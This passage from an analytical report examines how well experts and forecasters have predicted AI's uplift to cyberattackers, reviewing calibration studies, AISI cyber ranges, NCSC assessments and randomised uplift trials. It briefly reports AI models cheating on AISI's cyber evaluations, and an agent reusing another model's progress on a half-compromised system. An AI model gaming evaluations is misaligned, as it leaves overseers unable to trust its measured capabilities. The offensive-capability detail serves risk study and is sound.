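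*Quantifying information security risks using expert judgment elicitation* (Ryan, Mazzuchi and colleagues, 2012) probably drew on the same panel, since Cooke and Juliana Lopez de la Cruz co-wrote it, and Lopez de la Cruz's 2004 Delft thesis was on this subject. The team wanted starting distributions for models of cyberattacks and turned to experts because nobody had collected enough sound data, the same reason SaferAI later gave. The result shows that security specialists can produce calibrated ranges. But the study predates today's AI models by many years, so its seed questions could not have tested what experts know about them.

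Experts scored worse when their judgements were checked against real attacks. In *Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks*, Holm, Sommestad and colleagues questioned 15 experts who took part in a cyber defence exercise. In a remote code execution attack, the attacker runs commands on someone else's machine over a network. The experts judged how much the chance of success depends on the attacker's access, a memory protection, and the severity of the flaws for which exploits were available. The researchers compared the answers with attacks carried out in the exercise and concluded that experts "in general provide fairly inaccurate advice" at this level of detail. These experts knew the environment and the attacks used existing tools, which gave them an advantage that an uplift panel lacks.

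The largest study, *Indicators of expert judgement and their significance* (2014), examines how to recognise a calibrated security expert without seed questions. It covers four surveys on different areas of cybersecurity, with 271 participants in total. It compares each person's calibration, measured against actual observations, with three substitutes: agreement with the group, experience, and self-rated knowledge.

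Agreement with the group correlated with calibration at 0.407 on average. Neither experience nor self-rated knowledge correlated significantly with calibration, though people who rated themselves highly tended to be more experienced. The surveys could have missed a weak link, because they averaged 68 people, and at that size a correlation below about 0.24 wouldn't count as significant. But an organiser who picks people for their long careers and confidence needs a strong link, which these surveys make unlikely.

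Agreement is only a modest guide as well. If both measures have roughly bell-shaped distributions, a correlation of 0.407 means that, of two experts, the one who agrees more with the group is better calibrated about 63% of the time. (SaferAI's "coherence to consensus" instead measures whether experts widen their ranges when they differ from the group.) Agreement probably predicts calibration because independent errors cancel, which leaves the group's average near the truth. Experts may well share the same error about AI uplift, and selecting those who agree would then hide the error by removing anyone who had avoided it.

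Experience may fail to improve calibration because security work gives little feedback on probabilities. De Wit, Pieters and van Gelder (2025) point out in *Sources of security risk information* that exact historical information about malicious acts is often lacking. A penetration tester, whom companies hire to break into their systems, soon learns whether she got in, but a consultant who gives a client a 10% chance of a serious breach this year learns almost nothing about the accuracy of that estimate if no breach occurs.

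### Whether training helps

Calibration training gives people practice questions, reveals the answers and shows them how often their ranges missed. Cooke's panels usually include a short version with about five questions. The Delft results don't show that more training produces calibrated panels, though training seems sensible. Cooke and Goossens report that a series of European and American nuclear safety studies invested the most in training. In three of that series' seven panels, the equally weighted combination scored 0.001 or less for calibration, while it scored 0.05 or below in only four of the other 38 Delft panels. The nuclear panels mostly had more seed questions, which makes poor calibration easier to detect, and their subjects may have been harder, so this isn't evidence that training did harm.

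The choice of practice questions probably matters. Cooke and Goossens cite research in which performance on general-knowledge questions didn't predict performance in an expert's own field. A security specialist who has learned to give sensible ranges for the lengths of rivers may still be overconfident about ransomware. There is little evidence on calibration training for security staff. An uplift panel could easily add some by training a random half of its members and scoring everyone on the same seed questions.

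### Seed questions for an uplift panel

Hanea and Nane prefer seed questions on the same subject as the real questions, with answers that become known only after the experts have responded, so that nobody can look them up. They also want seed questions to make people reason about uncertainty rather than recall facts. The table lists five possible seed questions for an uplift panel.

| Possible seed question | What it would test | What it would leave open |
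|---|---|---|
| What share of off-the-shelf exploits will work, unmodified, in a new test network? | The baseline for unskilled attackers | What AI adds |
| What will the average ransom be next quarter, among victims who pay? | Knowledge of damage | Whether AI changes ransoms |
| How many hours will the next model need to break into a government test network? | Knowledge of AI capability | Whether criminals would use it well |
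| In what share of a security firm's cases next quarter will investigators find that attackers used AI? | Knowledge of adoption | Whether those attacks needed AI |
| In an unpublished trial, how many percentage points will AI add to novices' success rate? | Uplift on a set task | Real criminals and live targets |

Experiments can supply answers to the first question. In *So long, and thanks for only using readily available scripts*, Holm and Sommestad (2017) ran 1,223 exploit attempts, choosing each exploit from the results of an automated scan. Eight (0.65%) succeeded, all with the same exploit module. A specialist whose 90% range was 5% to 40% would have been far off. Because the result is public, organisers could use this experiment for practice but would need a new one for scoring.

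Companies' own records are another source. In *Experiences from using indicators to validate expert judgments in security risk analysis*, Ligaarden, Refsdal and Stølen (2012) used indicators from historical data to check the likelihoods that experts had given in one client's risk analysis. An organiser could turn similar private data into seed questions, provided nobody on the panel worked for the client.

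Some measurable quantities make bad seed questions. In a study of space debris, Cooke's team asked experts how many tracked fragments had entered orbit in particular years. The experts assumed steady growth, but the numbers varied almost at random, so the questions didn't test what they knew. Asking for the number of phishing attacks in 2023 would have been a similar mistake. An expert could have fully understood what ChatGPT did for criminals and still have missed the number by failing to foresee the closure of Freenom.

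The seed questions must also have the same format as the real questions. SaferAI treats an expert's best guess as the most likely value, whereas Cooke's score requires a median. For a lopsided quantity such as the number of criminal groups, the most likely value is often well below the median, so an expert who answered SaferAI's question honestly would lose points. The panel would have to ask for percentiles on both the seed questions and the real ones.

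The length of the questionnaire is also a problem. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions for a workshop of a day or more with up to 35 other questions, but SaferAI's ransomware questionnaire already had 50 estimates. Covering three levels of AI ability instead of five would reduce that to 30, and adding 15 seed questions would bring the total to 45.

Only two or three of nine experts would score above 0.05 at the pass rate in Cooke's later studies, so a performance-weighted result could depend on just those few. A panel of that size would do better to publish the equally weighted figure first and the performance-weighted one beside it, so that readers can see whether the better-scoring experts expect much less uplift than the others.

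Even good seed questions may not identify who is good at estimating uplift, because uplift is measured against what would have happened without AI. An expert can know how much victims pay in ransoms today but not how much they would have paid if attackers had no AI. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on one another. Estimating uplift requires the second skill, because it involves judging how an attacker's success depends on access to AI. Seed questions about single quantities might therefore lead to giving the most weight to experts who are worse at estimating uplift.

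The trial question comes closest to avoiding this, if the organisers score the predicted difference itself. An expert who expects the success rate to rise from 20% to 30%, when it rises from 50% to 60%, has misjudged both levels but got the uplift right. But a trial can supply such seeds only for tasks that volunteers can attempt in a laboratory. It can't measure how many more gangs will take up ransomware, the kind of quantity SaferAI's experts disagreed about most.

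## How forecasts of AI cyber capability and attacks turned out

Forecasts that specify a date are a rougher test of experts than seed questions, but some can now be checked because their dates have passed. Forecasters have predicted how good AI models would become at hacking and how much damage attackers would do. They mostly underestimated the models' hacking ability. Their forecasts of damage look better so far, partly because many were too vague to be proved wrong.

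### The worm panel's threshold

In GovAI's survey on computer worms, experts and superforecasters also estimated when AI would reach Elite Exploit Uplift, the point at which it would enable a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months. Halstead and Righetti give median dates of 2031 for experts and 2029 for superforecasters in their summary, but later in the study they give 2032 and 2030 for the first wave, in the summer of 2025. The dates in the summary may come from the second wave, in which only four experts took part.

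Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look too late. When the respondents answered, AI models were good at finding software flaws but bad at turning them into working attacks. In early 2026, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 try to exploit flaws it had found in Firefox. The model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000, and only against a test version that lacked some of the browser's protections. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, produced 181 working exploits for the same flaws. In another test, it wrote demonstration exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed flaws in the Windows kernel, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release.

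They still didn't declare the threshold met. An elite exploit has to meet four criteria at once, and none of the exploits Anthropic described met all four. One of the closest gave full control of FreeBSD servers over a network without any action by the victim, but FreeBSD runs on far fewer than the 10 million systems the study requires. Anthropic's results also came from expert teams with very large computing budgets, whereas the threshold concerns moderately skilled people working alone. Finally, Anthropic had not publicly released a version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards.

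Public release greatly affects how much damage a model can do, but scoring the forecasts doesn't seem to require it. The threshold depends on the result of a trial, and only the trial's participants need access to the model. If 100 moderately skilled hackers had an unrestricted model for three months and 25 of them produced elite exploits, AI would have reached the threshold even if nobody else could use that model. Nobody can score the forecast dates until someone runs such a trial. Even an early result wouldn't prove the experts miscalibrated, because a median of 2031 leaves a 50% chance of an earlier date. We would need to know what chance they gave to 2026 or 2027.

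Later evidence hasn't settled the matter. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for its predecessor, while neither model solved any of the "Elite" ones (Irregular's own label, unrelated to the worm study's criteria). AISI found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. At that lag, an open model would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. But AISI warned that the measured lag doesn't predict whether open models will repeat Mythos Preview's jump.

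### Forecasts of test scores

Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to check. For the AI 2025 survey, 421 people predicted what AI would achieve by the end of that year. When they answered, the best score on Cybench, the benchmark that SaferAI also used, was 35%. The median forecast was 62% and the actual score was 82%, according to Epoch AI, a research group that analysed the results.

Of the survey's five benchmarks, respondents were furthest off on Cybench. They were almost exactly right about a mathematics test and a test of machine-learning research, 13 points too low on computer use, and 7 points too high on software engineering. Epoch AI read the few dozen written explanations and suggests two reasons for the Cybench error. Some respondents hadn't extended the existing trend, and many thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test because these would attract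 scrutiny. The second mistake concerns companies' behaviour rather than the pace of AI research.

Few of these forecasters were probably security specialists. The organisers recruited them mainly through social media and a newsletter, and most of those with AI experience had at most five years of it. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Since even a group this confident about AI underestimated its progress on Cybench, more sceptical people probably did too.

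A forecast's accuracy also depends on which model's result it is judged against. If the question had been about Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 55% that year, a forecast of 62% would have been slightly too high.

The survey's other cyber question asked whether OpenAI would report a cybersecurity score of "Medium" or higher, before safeguards, under its own risk ratings by the end of 2025. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI* gives the exact wording. The median forecast in the survey was 60%, and OpenAI did report such a score. Forecasts like this are commonly graded with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The median forecast scored (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. But this question tested whether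 people could predict a judgement by OpenAI's specialists. If those specialists had been too alarmed or too relaxed, the forecasters would have had to predict the error.

### A larger tournament with no cyber results

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022, offers a longer record. In it, 169 superforecasters and specialists in various fields made forecasts on 172 questions, 38 of which had known answers by mid-2025. Four of the reported results concern AI's performance on tests, and none concerns cyberattacks. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what actually happened.

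| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters did worse on all four questions, although the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38. In the worm survey, by contrast, superforecasters gave the earlier date. Superforecasters evidently aren't consistently cautious or bold about AI.

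The participants overestimated progress in removing carbon dioxide from the air. They expected direct air capture to reach at least 0.32 million tonnes a year by 2024, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Adjusting all their forecasts toward faster change would therefore have made their climate forecasts worse.

Individual participants were also no more accurate than two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the group's median improved accuracy a lot, but the institute found no evidence that the median was more accurate than extending the trend. This is partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly. To extend the trend in AI's hacking skills, a forecaster has to choose which trend to use.

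### What the government's test networks showed

AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, which raised the implied yearly growth from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too, so a forecast that extended the November trend would have been too low.

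Some of the change may come from how AISI measured it. For its February estimate, AISI limited how much computing a model could use on each task, and it later found that raising such limits changes how fast AI appears to improve. AISI also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which could make some scores too high.

AISI's cyber ranges are a more concrete test. They are simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. The oldest of the three in the table, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, and Zero Energy is the hardened company network that the two Astra models broke into.

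| Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Before April, no model had finished The Last Ones. AISI reported that Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. The figures for the newer version come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With only ten attempts per version, the rise from three successes to six could easily be luck, but luck would not explain the rise from no successes to 12 out of 12 on Zero Energy.

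AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the institute built its harder ranges after April, in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, so Zero Energy went unsolved for less than eight months. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected it to remain unsolved "for a lot longer". Few people could have been better informed, since AISI had designed the network and tested the earlier models on it. But "a lot longer" gives no date or probability, so nobody can score the forecast for accuracy.

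The result is also only about capability. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the test doesn't show that a user of the public version could break into a real company. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. That price would stop few attackers who could get an unrestricted copy, but the test couldn't show how many would use one or how often defenders would catch them.

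### The National Cyber Security Centre's predictions

The longest public series of predictions about harm comes from the NCSC. It published assessments of AI's effect on the cyber threat in January 2024 and May 2025, and a third, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, in November 2026. Its analysts use a standard government scale that ties each probability term to a range. "Unlikely" means 25–35%, "highly likely" means 80–90%, and "almost certain" means at least 95%. Readers can check these terms against events, which they can't do with a developer's phrase "cannot rule out".

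The table lists four NCSC predictions alongside later events. The first two come from *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* and the other two from *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*.

| Prediction | Term | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks over two years (January 2024) | "almost certainly" | Plausible, but the assessment named no count to check it against |
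| More advanced uses of AI will appear before 2025 (January 2024) | "unlikely" | Probably right, though "advanced" has no exact definition |
| To 2027, AI will add volume and impact by improving known methods rather than creating new ones (May 2025) | "highly likely" | Matches the centre's reports of November 2026 |
| Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks will be developed by 2027 (May 2025) | "unlikely" | Models did something similar on a simulated network |

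The third prediction is the most impressive because it specified how AI would help. In November 2026, the NCSC reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen since September and that the attackers had exploited only familiar weaknesses, which fits the prediction. According to Martin, they were using software that security testers had built for practice attacks, which searches more thoroughly than people do without it. The NCSC made the prediction 18 months earlier, but it is also judging whether the prediction came true.

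The fourth prediction is harder to score. The NCSC also wrote, without giving a probability, that skilled people "will need to remain in the loop". In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work and people did the rest. A year later, GPT-6.2 Astra needed no human help on Zero Energy. Whether that result counts against the prediction depends on whether "attacks" includes tests and whether a network without defenders is an "advanced" target. Even if it does count, about three in ten events that the NCSC calls "unlikely" should happen, so one wouldn't show that its analysts are miscalibrated.

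The assessments also contain reasonable caveats that a forecaster can cite after almost any miss, which makes it harder to show that a forecast was wrong. The 2024 assessment assumes no significant breakthrough in AI, and the 2025 assessment warns that "technical surprise is likely".

The 2024 assessment includes one of the few uplift estimates that a government has published. It rates AI's help to three classes of attacker on five tasks, on a scale from "no uplift" to "significant uplift". Novices, for example, get significant uplift in phishing and other deception but none in moving between machines inside a network. The ratings have no units, so it's unclear whether a gain of 10 percentage points would be "minimal" or "moderate". Comparing them with later trials could at best show whether the analysts ranked the tasks correctly.

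A more recent warning is vaguer still. On 3 November 2026, according to Martin, the centre's chief executive, Richard Horne, spoke of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months. "Real prospect" isn't a term on the government scale, and a marked rise reported three weeks later can't confirm the forecast, because it had begun in September. The centre's annual review, published the same day, contains a forecast that will be easier to score. It says attackers are "highly likely" to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028.

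### Forecasts of harm with fixed rules

Forecasting platforms avoid much of this vagueness by setting rules in advance for how each question will be resolved. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) covered critical infrastructure in 19 large countries from December 2025 to the end of June 2026. The final combined forecast from 67 people was a 4% chance, and under the question's rules, no such attack occurred.

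The final forecast of 4% has an excellent Brier score of 0.0016 because the event didn't happen, but we can learn little from that score. A forecast of 20% would also have correctly rated the event unlikely, and this outcome is only 1.2 times as likely if the true chance was 4% as if it was 20% (0.96 / 0.80). The final forecast is also the easiest to get right, since little time remains for the event to happen. The average forecast over all six months would be a fairer test.

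The rules also left out most of what has happened since, because they excluded purely criminal attacks and the question closed two months before the rise that the NCSC observed. But a credible news report calling an attack "AI-assisted" was enough to establish AI's role, and as little as $1 million in losses could count as disruption. If a state's hackers had used AI only to write the emails for an attack they could have carried out anyway, the question could have resolved "yes" without any uplift.

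The Forecasting Research Institute came closer to asking about uplift in its repeated survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In May and June 2026, it asked experts how much money victims would report losing to cybercrime if AI progressed slowly and if it progressed rapidly. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI for 2025. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers.

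| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Nobody can score these forecasts yet, because 2026 isn't over. The FBI's figures, once published, will test only one column, since AI can't progress both slowly and rapidly. Nobody will therefore ever be able to check the difference between the columns, which is the part that resembles uplift.

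Reported losses doubled between 2022 and 2025. If they keep doubling every three years, as the trend rule that did so well in the tournament predicts, they will reach about $84 billion in 2031. That is more than the median expert expects, even with rapid progress. The experts may have good reasons to expect slower growth.

### Why more attacks don't measure uplift

The NCSC concluded in its 2024 assessment that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of cyber operations "will indicate that threat actors have been able ...". The reports of autumn 2026 show why that inference is unsafe. According to the NCSC, the new AI tools are noisy, meaning that defenders can easily detect them. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a month and victims notice 20% of them, so 200 appear in the statistics. If the same attackers switch to noisier tools and victims notice 40%, 400 appear, even though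 the number of attempts and successes hasn't changed.

Counts of software flaws are even harder to interpret, because defenders use AI to look for flaws too. Horne said that the Linux operating system project had patched more than a thousand flaws in one month. A British government project that used AI to search live government networks found hundreds of possible security problems, some critical. Each discovery raises the count of known flaws, but fixing a flaw before an attacker finds it makes systems safer.

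Investigators could start to estimate uplift from incidents by comparing groups that adopted the new tools in September with similar groups that hadn't, both before and after that date. The comparison would be imperfect because more ambitious groups may adopt new tools sooner, but it would include a baseline.

### How much a few surprises can show

A sceptic could object that none of this is strong evidence about calibration. Well-calibrated people are regularly surprised, and journalists write about the test network that was compromised early rather than the one that lasted as long as everyone expected. One result with a forecast probability of 2.3% is unremarkable among the tournament's 38 answered questions.

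Surprising results still count as evidence, although the objection is right about any single miss. Suppose a group of forecasters gives each of several AI milestones a 10% chance. We start out 80% confident that about 10% of such milestones happen, and we leave a 20% chance that the true share is 40%. If one of the milestones happens, our confidence in the group should fall to 50%, and if a second, unrelated one also happens, it should fall to 20%.

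The four AI results in the tournament are related because they all reflect the same unexpectedly fast progress in language models, so together they may deserve little more weight than one surprise. The same applies to Cybench and AISI's ranges, where every result comes from a few companies' models. A reasonable response is to move forecasts of cyber capability earlier and widen their uncertainty, without concluding that the forecasters are bad at probabilities in general.

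These surprises all concern what models can do, so they also give no reason to multiply experts' estimates of damage by a correction factor. In the tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with how large they thought the long-term risks to humanity were. Judging harm from cyberattacks is a different task, but the finding is a reason to be cautious about trusting someone's damage estimates because they predicted a benchmark score well. The NCSC could start a track record for forecasts of harm by publishing, each January, a 90% range for the number of serious incidents it expects to handle that year.

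## What controlled studies of attackers with AI have measured

A controlled uplift study has a comparison group, which a count of serious incidents lacks. In the most reliable studies, researchers randomly choose who gets AI. AISI commissioned RAND's trial to find out how much AI helps attackers below expert level.

### The RAND trial

Aguirre and colleagues ran the trial between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants, who were either novices or people with technical training, had eight hours for the challenges. The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws, and they formed three attack chains, each a complete operation.

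The half of participants who had AI could use models including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used the models as chatbots, so the AI could explain a step or write a command, but the participants had to carry it out.

The gains of 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants were on the easiest chain. Hardly anyone finished the harder chains, with or without AI, and AI's effects on completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant.

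AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seems to have given people some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, instead of improving every step equally. If that also happens outside the laboratory, AI may increase the number of people who attempt attacks more than it increases each attempt's chance of success, though failed attempts do little damage.

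The speed results are harder to interpret because they cover only people who finished. Suppose that without AI, only the five quickest novices finish, in two hours each. With AI, five equally quick novices finish in one hour each and five slower ones finish in three. Both groups average two hours, even though AI halved the time for the quick novices. The measured 2.2-fold gain in speed among novices could therefore be too low, though it too was not statistically significant.

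### How large an effect the trial could miss

A result that isn't statistically significant is one that chance could plausibly have produced. It doesn't show that AI had no effect. A trial's statistical power is its probability of detecting an effect of a given size. With *n* people in each group, and success rates of *p₁* without AI and *p₂* with it, the smallest difference that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly:

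smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance from one trial to the next. A measured difference has to reach 1.96 standard errors to pass the usual 5% significance test. For the trial to have an 80% chance of passing, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total.

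Splitting 157 people equally puts about 78 in each group. If half of each group were novices, about 39 novices had AI and 39 didn't. The table applies the formula to groups of those sizes.

| Success rate without AI | Smallest detectable gain, 78 per group | Smallest detectable gain, 39 per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 points | 22 points |
| 25% | 21 points | 30 points |
| 50% | 21 points | 29 points |

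An 18-point gain among novices is below every figure in the last column. If novices' success rate without AI was 25% and AI really added 18 points, a trial of this size would get a significant result only about 40% of the time. The 95% confidence interval around the observed gain would run from about −3 to +39 points, so AI might have had no effect on novices or might have more than doubled their success rate.

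The trial also can't establish that novices gained more than technical participants. If the technical group's baseline was 50%, the interval around its 5-point gain would run from −17 to +27 points, which covers most of the novices' interval.

Reliably detecting an 18-point gain would take about 105 novices in each group, and detecting a 5-point gain from a baseline of 50% would take about 1,560. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a list of 33 recommendations for such trials, sets a stricter significance threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims. At that threshold, detecting the 18-point gain would take about 180 novices in each group.

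Researchers can get more information from fewer people by counting the steps each person completes. Che, Poveda and colleagues did this in *Script Kiddie Uplift* with 38 novices, who made 101 attempts at eight simple attack tasks. Those who worked with AI-written code got an average of 0.88 steps further than those who had only the internet (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71).

A second, task-by-task analysis of the same experiment was inconclusive, which Che and colleagues attribute to having only eight tasks. It estimated a 59% chance that a random person with the code would outperform a random person without it. The interval, 46% to 72%, includes 50%, which would mean no effect. Also, a participant who gets one step further has not necessarily broken in.

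On RAND's harder chains, a trial of this size can easily miss an important effect. If AI raised novices' chance of finishing one from 0.1% to 5%, a fiftyfold increase, a group of 39 novices with AI would still have about a one-in-seven chance of producing no successes. That increase would matter a great deal if thousands of people attempted the attack.

### The same challenges with an agent

By the time RAND published the trial in May 2026, newer models could do what its participants could not. Four weeks later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) published a retest, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, in which they gave the challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic program that lets a model run commands itself. Using Sonnet and Opus 4.6, it solved every challenge, each in less than an hour, for under $20 in total. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful security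 knowledge, and people intervened only when processes stalled.

The retest included no novices and no group without AI, so it measured what an agent can do, not how much one helps a novice. The researchers knew that each challenge had a solution, and they could recognise a stalled process. A novice would have to think of using an agent, install it, get past any refusals and keep it running.

Still, the agent's success suggests how large the uplift could be. Suppose novices finish a hard chain 1% of the time without AI, and the agent always finishes it when set up properly. If every novice set it up properly, the uplift would be 99 percentage points. If only three in ten did and the rest gained nothing, it would be about 30 points. A new trial would have to measure what share of novices set the agent up properly.

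The retest also shows that the original trial is out of date. People with 2025 chatbots almost never finished the harder chains, but novice attackers can now use agents, so this result is no longer good evidence that current AI gives them little help. Sperisen and colleagues stress that the models in the retest were publicly available, unlike Claude Mythos Preview.

In the retest, one model used progress that a different model had already made on a target system, which saved time and money. Because that run didn't start from a clean system, its measured time and cost were probably too low. Sperisen and colleagues treat the episode as a warning that agents could exploit systems that earlier attackers had left half-compromised, which seems right.

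### Whether novices gain more than experts

In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), Meta tested whether its own model, Llama 3 405B, helped attackers. The company recruited 62 employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half novices with other technical backgrounds. Everyone spent an hour attacking a practice machine with a search engine, then an hour attacking another with a search engine and the model. With the model, the novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and the experts completed 6% fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant.

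Everyone worked without AI first and with it in the second hour, so practice may have raised the second-hour scores and tiredness may have lowered them. Wan and colleagues randomised which machine participants attacked first, but they should also have given half the participants the model first. They acknowledge that the study could detect only large effects. The trial is now mainly of historical interest, since participants had to copy text between a chat window and their terminal.

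A later study, *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026), avoided this problem by randomising which task came with AI. It covered reverse engineering, or working out what a program does without its source code. Attackers use it to look for flaws, and defenders use it to study malware. The 24 novices and 24 experts each analysed two programs, one with AI and one without. The default model was GPT-4o.

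The researchers scored each written explanation from 0 to 8 and divided the score by the minutes taken. With AI, novices' average rate rose from about 0.04 points a minute to 0.07, a gain of 98% before rounding, while experts' rate hardly changed. A higher rate can come from working faster, so the gain doesn't mean that novices understood twice as much. For example, a novice who scores 2 points in 20 minutes has a higher rate than one who scores 5 in an hour.

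EURECOM, a French research school whose staff worked on the study, says the novices with AI reached expert-level speed. Basque and colleagues found no significant difference between them and the experts, but with 24 people in each group, a comparison can reliably detect only gaps of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, so a considerable gap could remain. The novices' gain had a *p*-value of 0.03, which is significant at the usual 5% threshold but not at the stricter 0.5% one.

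AI also slowed some participants down. EURECOM reports that in about a fifth of sessions, participants followed false leads from the AI, such as flaws that didn't exist, and took up to twice as long as a result. Experts were among those most affected. An average uplift near zero can therefore result from large gains for some people and losses for others.

The largest comparison is also the least controlled. In November 2025, Hack The Box, a company that sells hacking exercises and training, held a 72-hour contest with 36 challenges. The company's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 human-only teams. It calls this a controlled comparison but describes no random assignment. Teams that arrive with a working AI agent may well be more skilled or determined than the average team.

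The report gives AI teams a 3.2-fold advantage across all active teams. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, it gives solve rates of 27% for AI teams and 16% for human teams, a ratio of 1.7. One reason the first figure is larger is that it averages the ratios for separate challenges, so a rarely solved challenge can raise it a lot. For example, if AI teams solve one challenge 60% of the time and another 5% of the time, while human teams solve them 40% and 1% of the time, the ratios are 1.5 and 5, which average 3.25. But the AI teams' average solve rate is only 1.6 times the human teams'.

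Hack The Box also finds that the advantage shrinks to 1.69 times among the top 5% of teams. This fits the idea that skilled people gain less, but the top 5% of the 120 AI teams is only six teams. The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32, but this is weak evidence that humans are better because there were eight times as many human teams.

It is unclear whether AI teams were faster or slower overall. Hack The Box says they were 43% faster across all teams that solved challenges, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* says they were slightly slower on average.

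Che and colleagues also found that weaker performers gained most, closing 47% of their gap to the top performers on average. Some of that gain could be luck, because a group picked for doing badly without AI will include people who had a bad day and would have done better the next time anyway. Together, the studies make it plausible that novices gained more from the AI of 2024 and 2025, but none is strong enough to give a reliable figure for the difference.

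### People and agents working together

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the newest trial, tested an AI agent instead of a chatbot. It paired 40 people by their experience of penetration testing and randomly chose one member of each pair to use AI. Everyone had eight hours to attack the same simulated network. The AI group used Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model.

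All 40 participants broke into the outer, internet-facing part of the network. Thirteen of the 20 with AI then compromised internal machines, compared with three of the 20 without. That is an uplift of 50 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 24 to 76 if we ignore the pairing. This trial had far fewer participants than RAND's, but its result was clear because the effect was so large.

Participants with AI also reported nearly three times as many valid security problems on average, 15.3 compared with 5.6 for those without it. However, the highest individual score came from someone without AI.

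The result depends heavily on this particular network. Twelve of the 13 AI users who reached internal machines got in through the same application. Two of the three people who reached them without AI used a network gateway, which worked for nobody in the AI group. If the network's designers had secured that one application, the difference between the groups might have been much smaller. A test on one network can't establish how often attackers would find such an easy entrance elsewhere.

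Yu and colleagues also let the agent work alone for the same length of time. It found 22 valid problems but never reached an internal machine. It kept working on one application. When a participant's agent stalled on the same application, the participant told it to try another and got further. This suggests that human direction helped, but the agent worked alone in only one run, and an agent that reaches an internal machine in half of its runs would have a 50% chance of failing in any one of them.

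*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 people, mostly undergraduates, in a 24-hour capture-the-flag contest with 17 new challenges. Participants often gave the AI poor instructions or too little context, and this limited them more than the model's reasoning did. The best agent working alone would have come second overall, at a cost of about $96. It was the best of 12 combinations of agent and model, though, so its result partly reflects the number of attempts. Everyone in the study could use AI, so it can't measure uplift.

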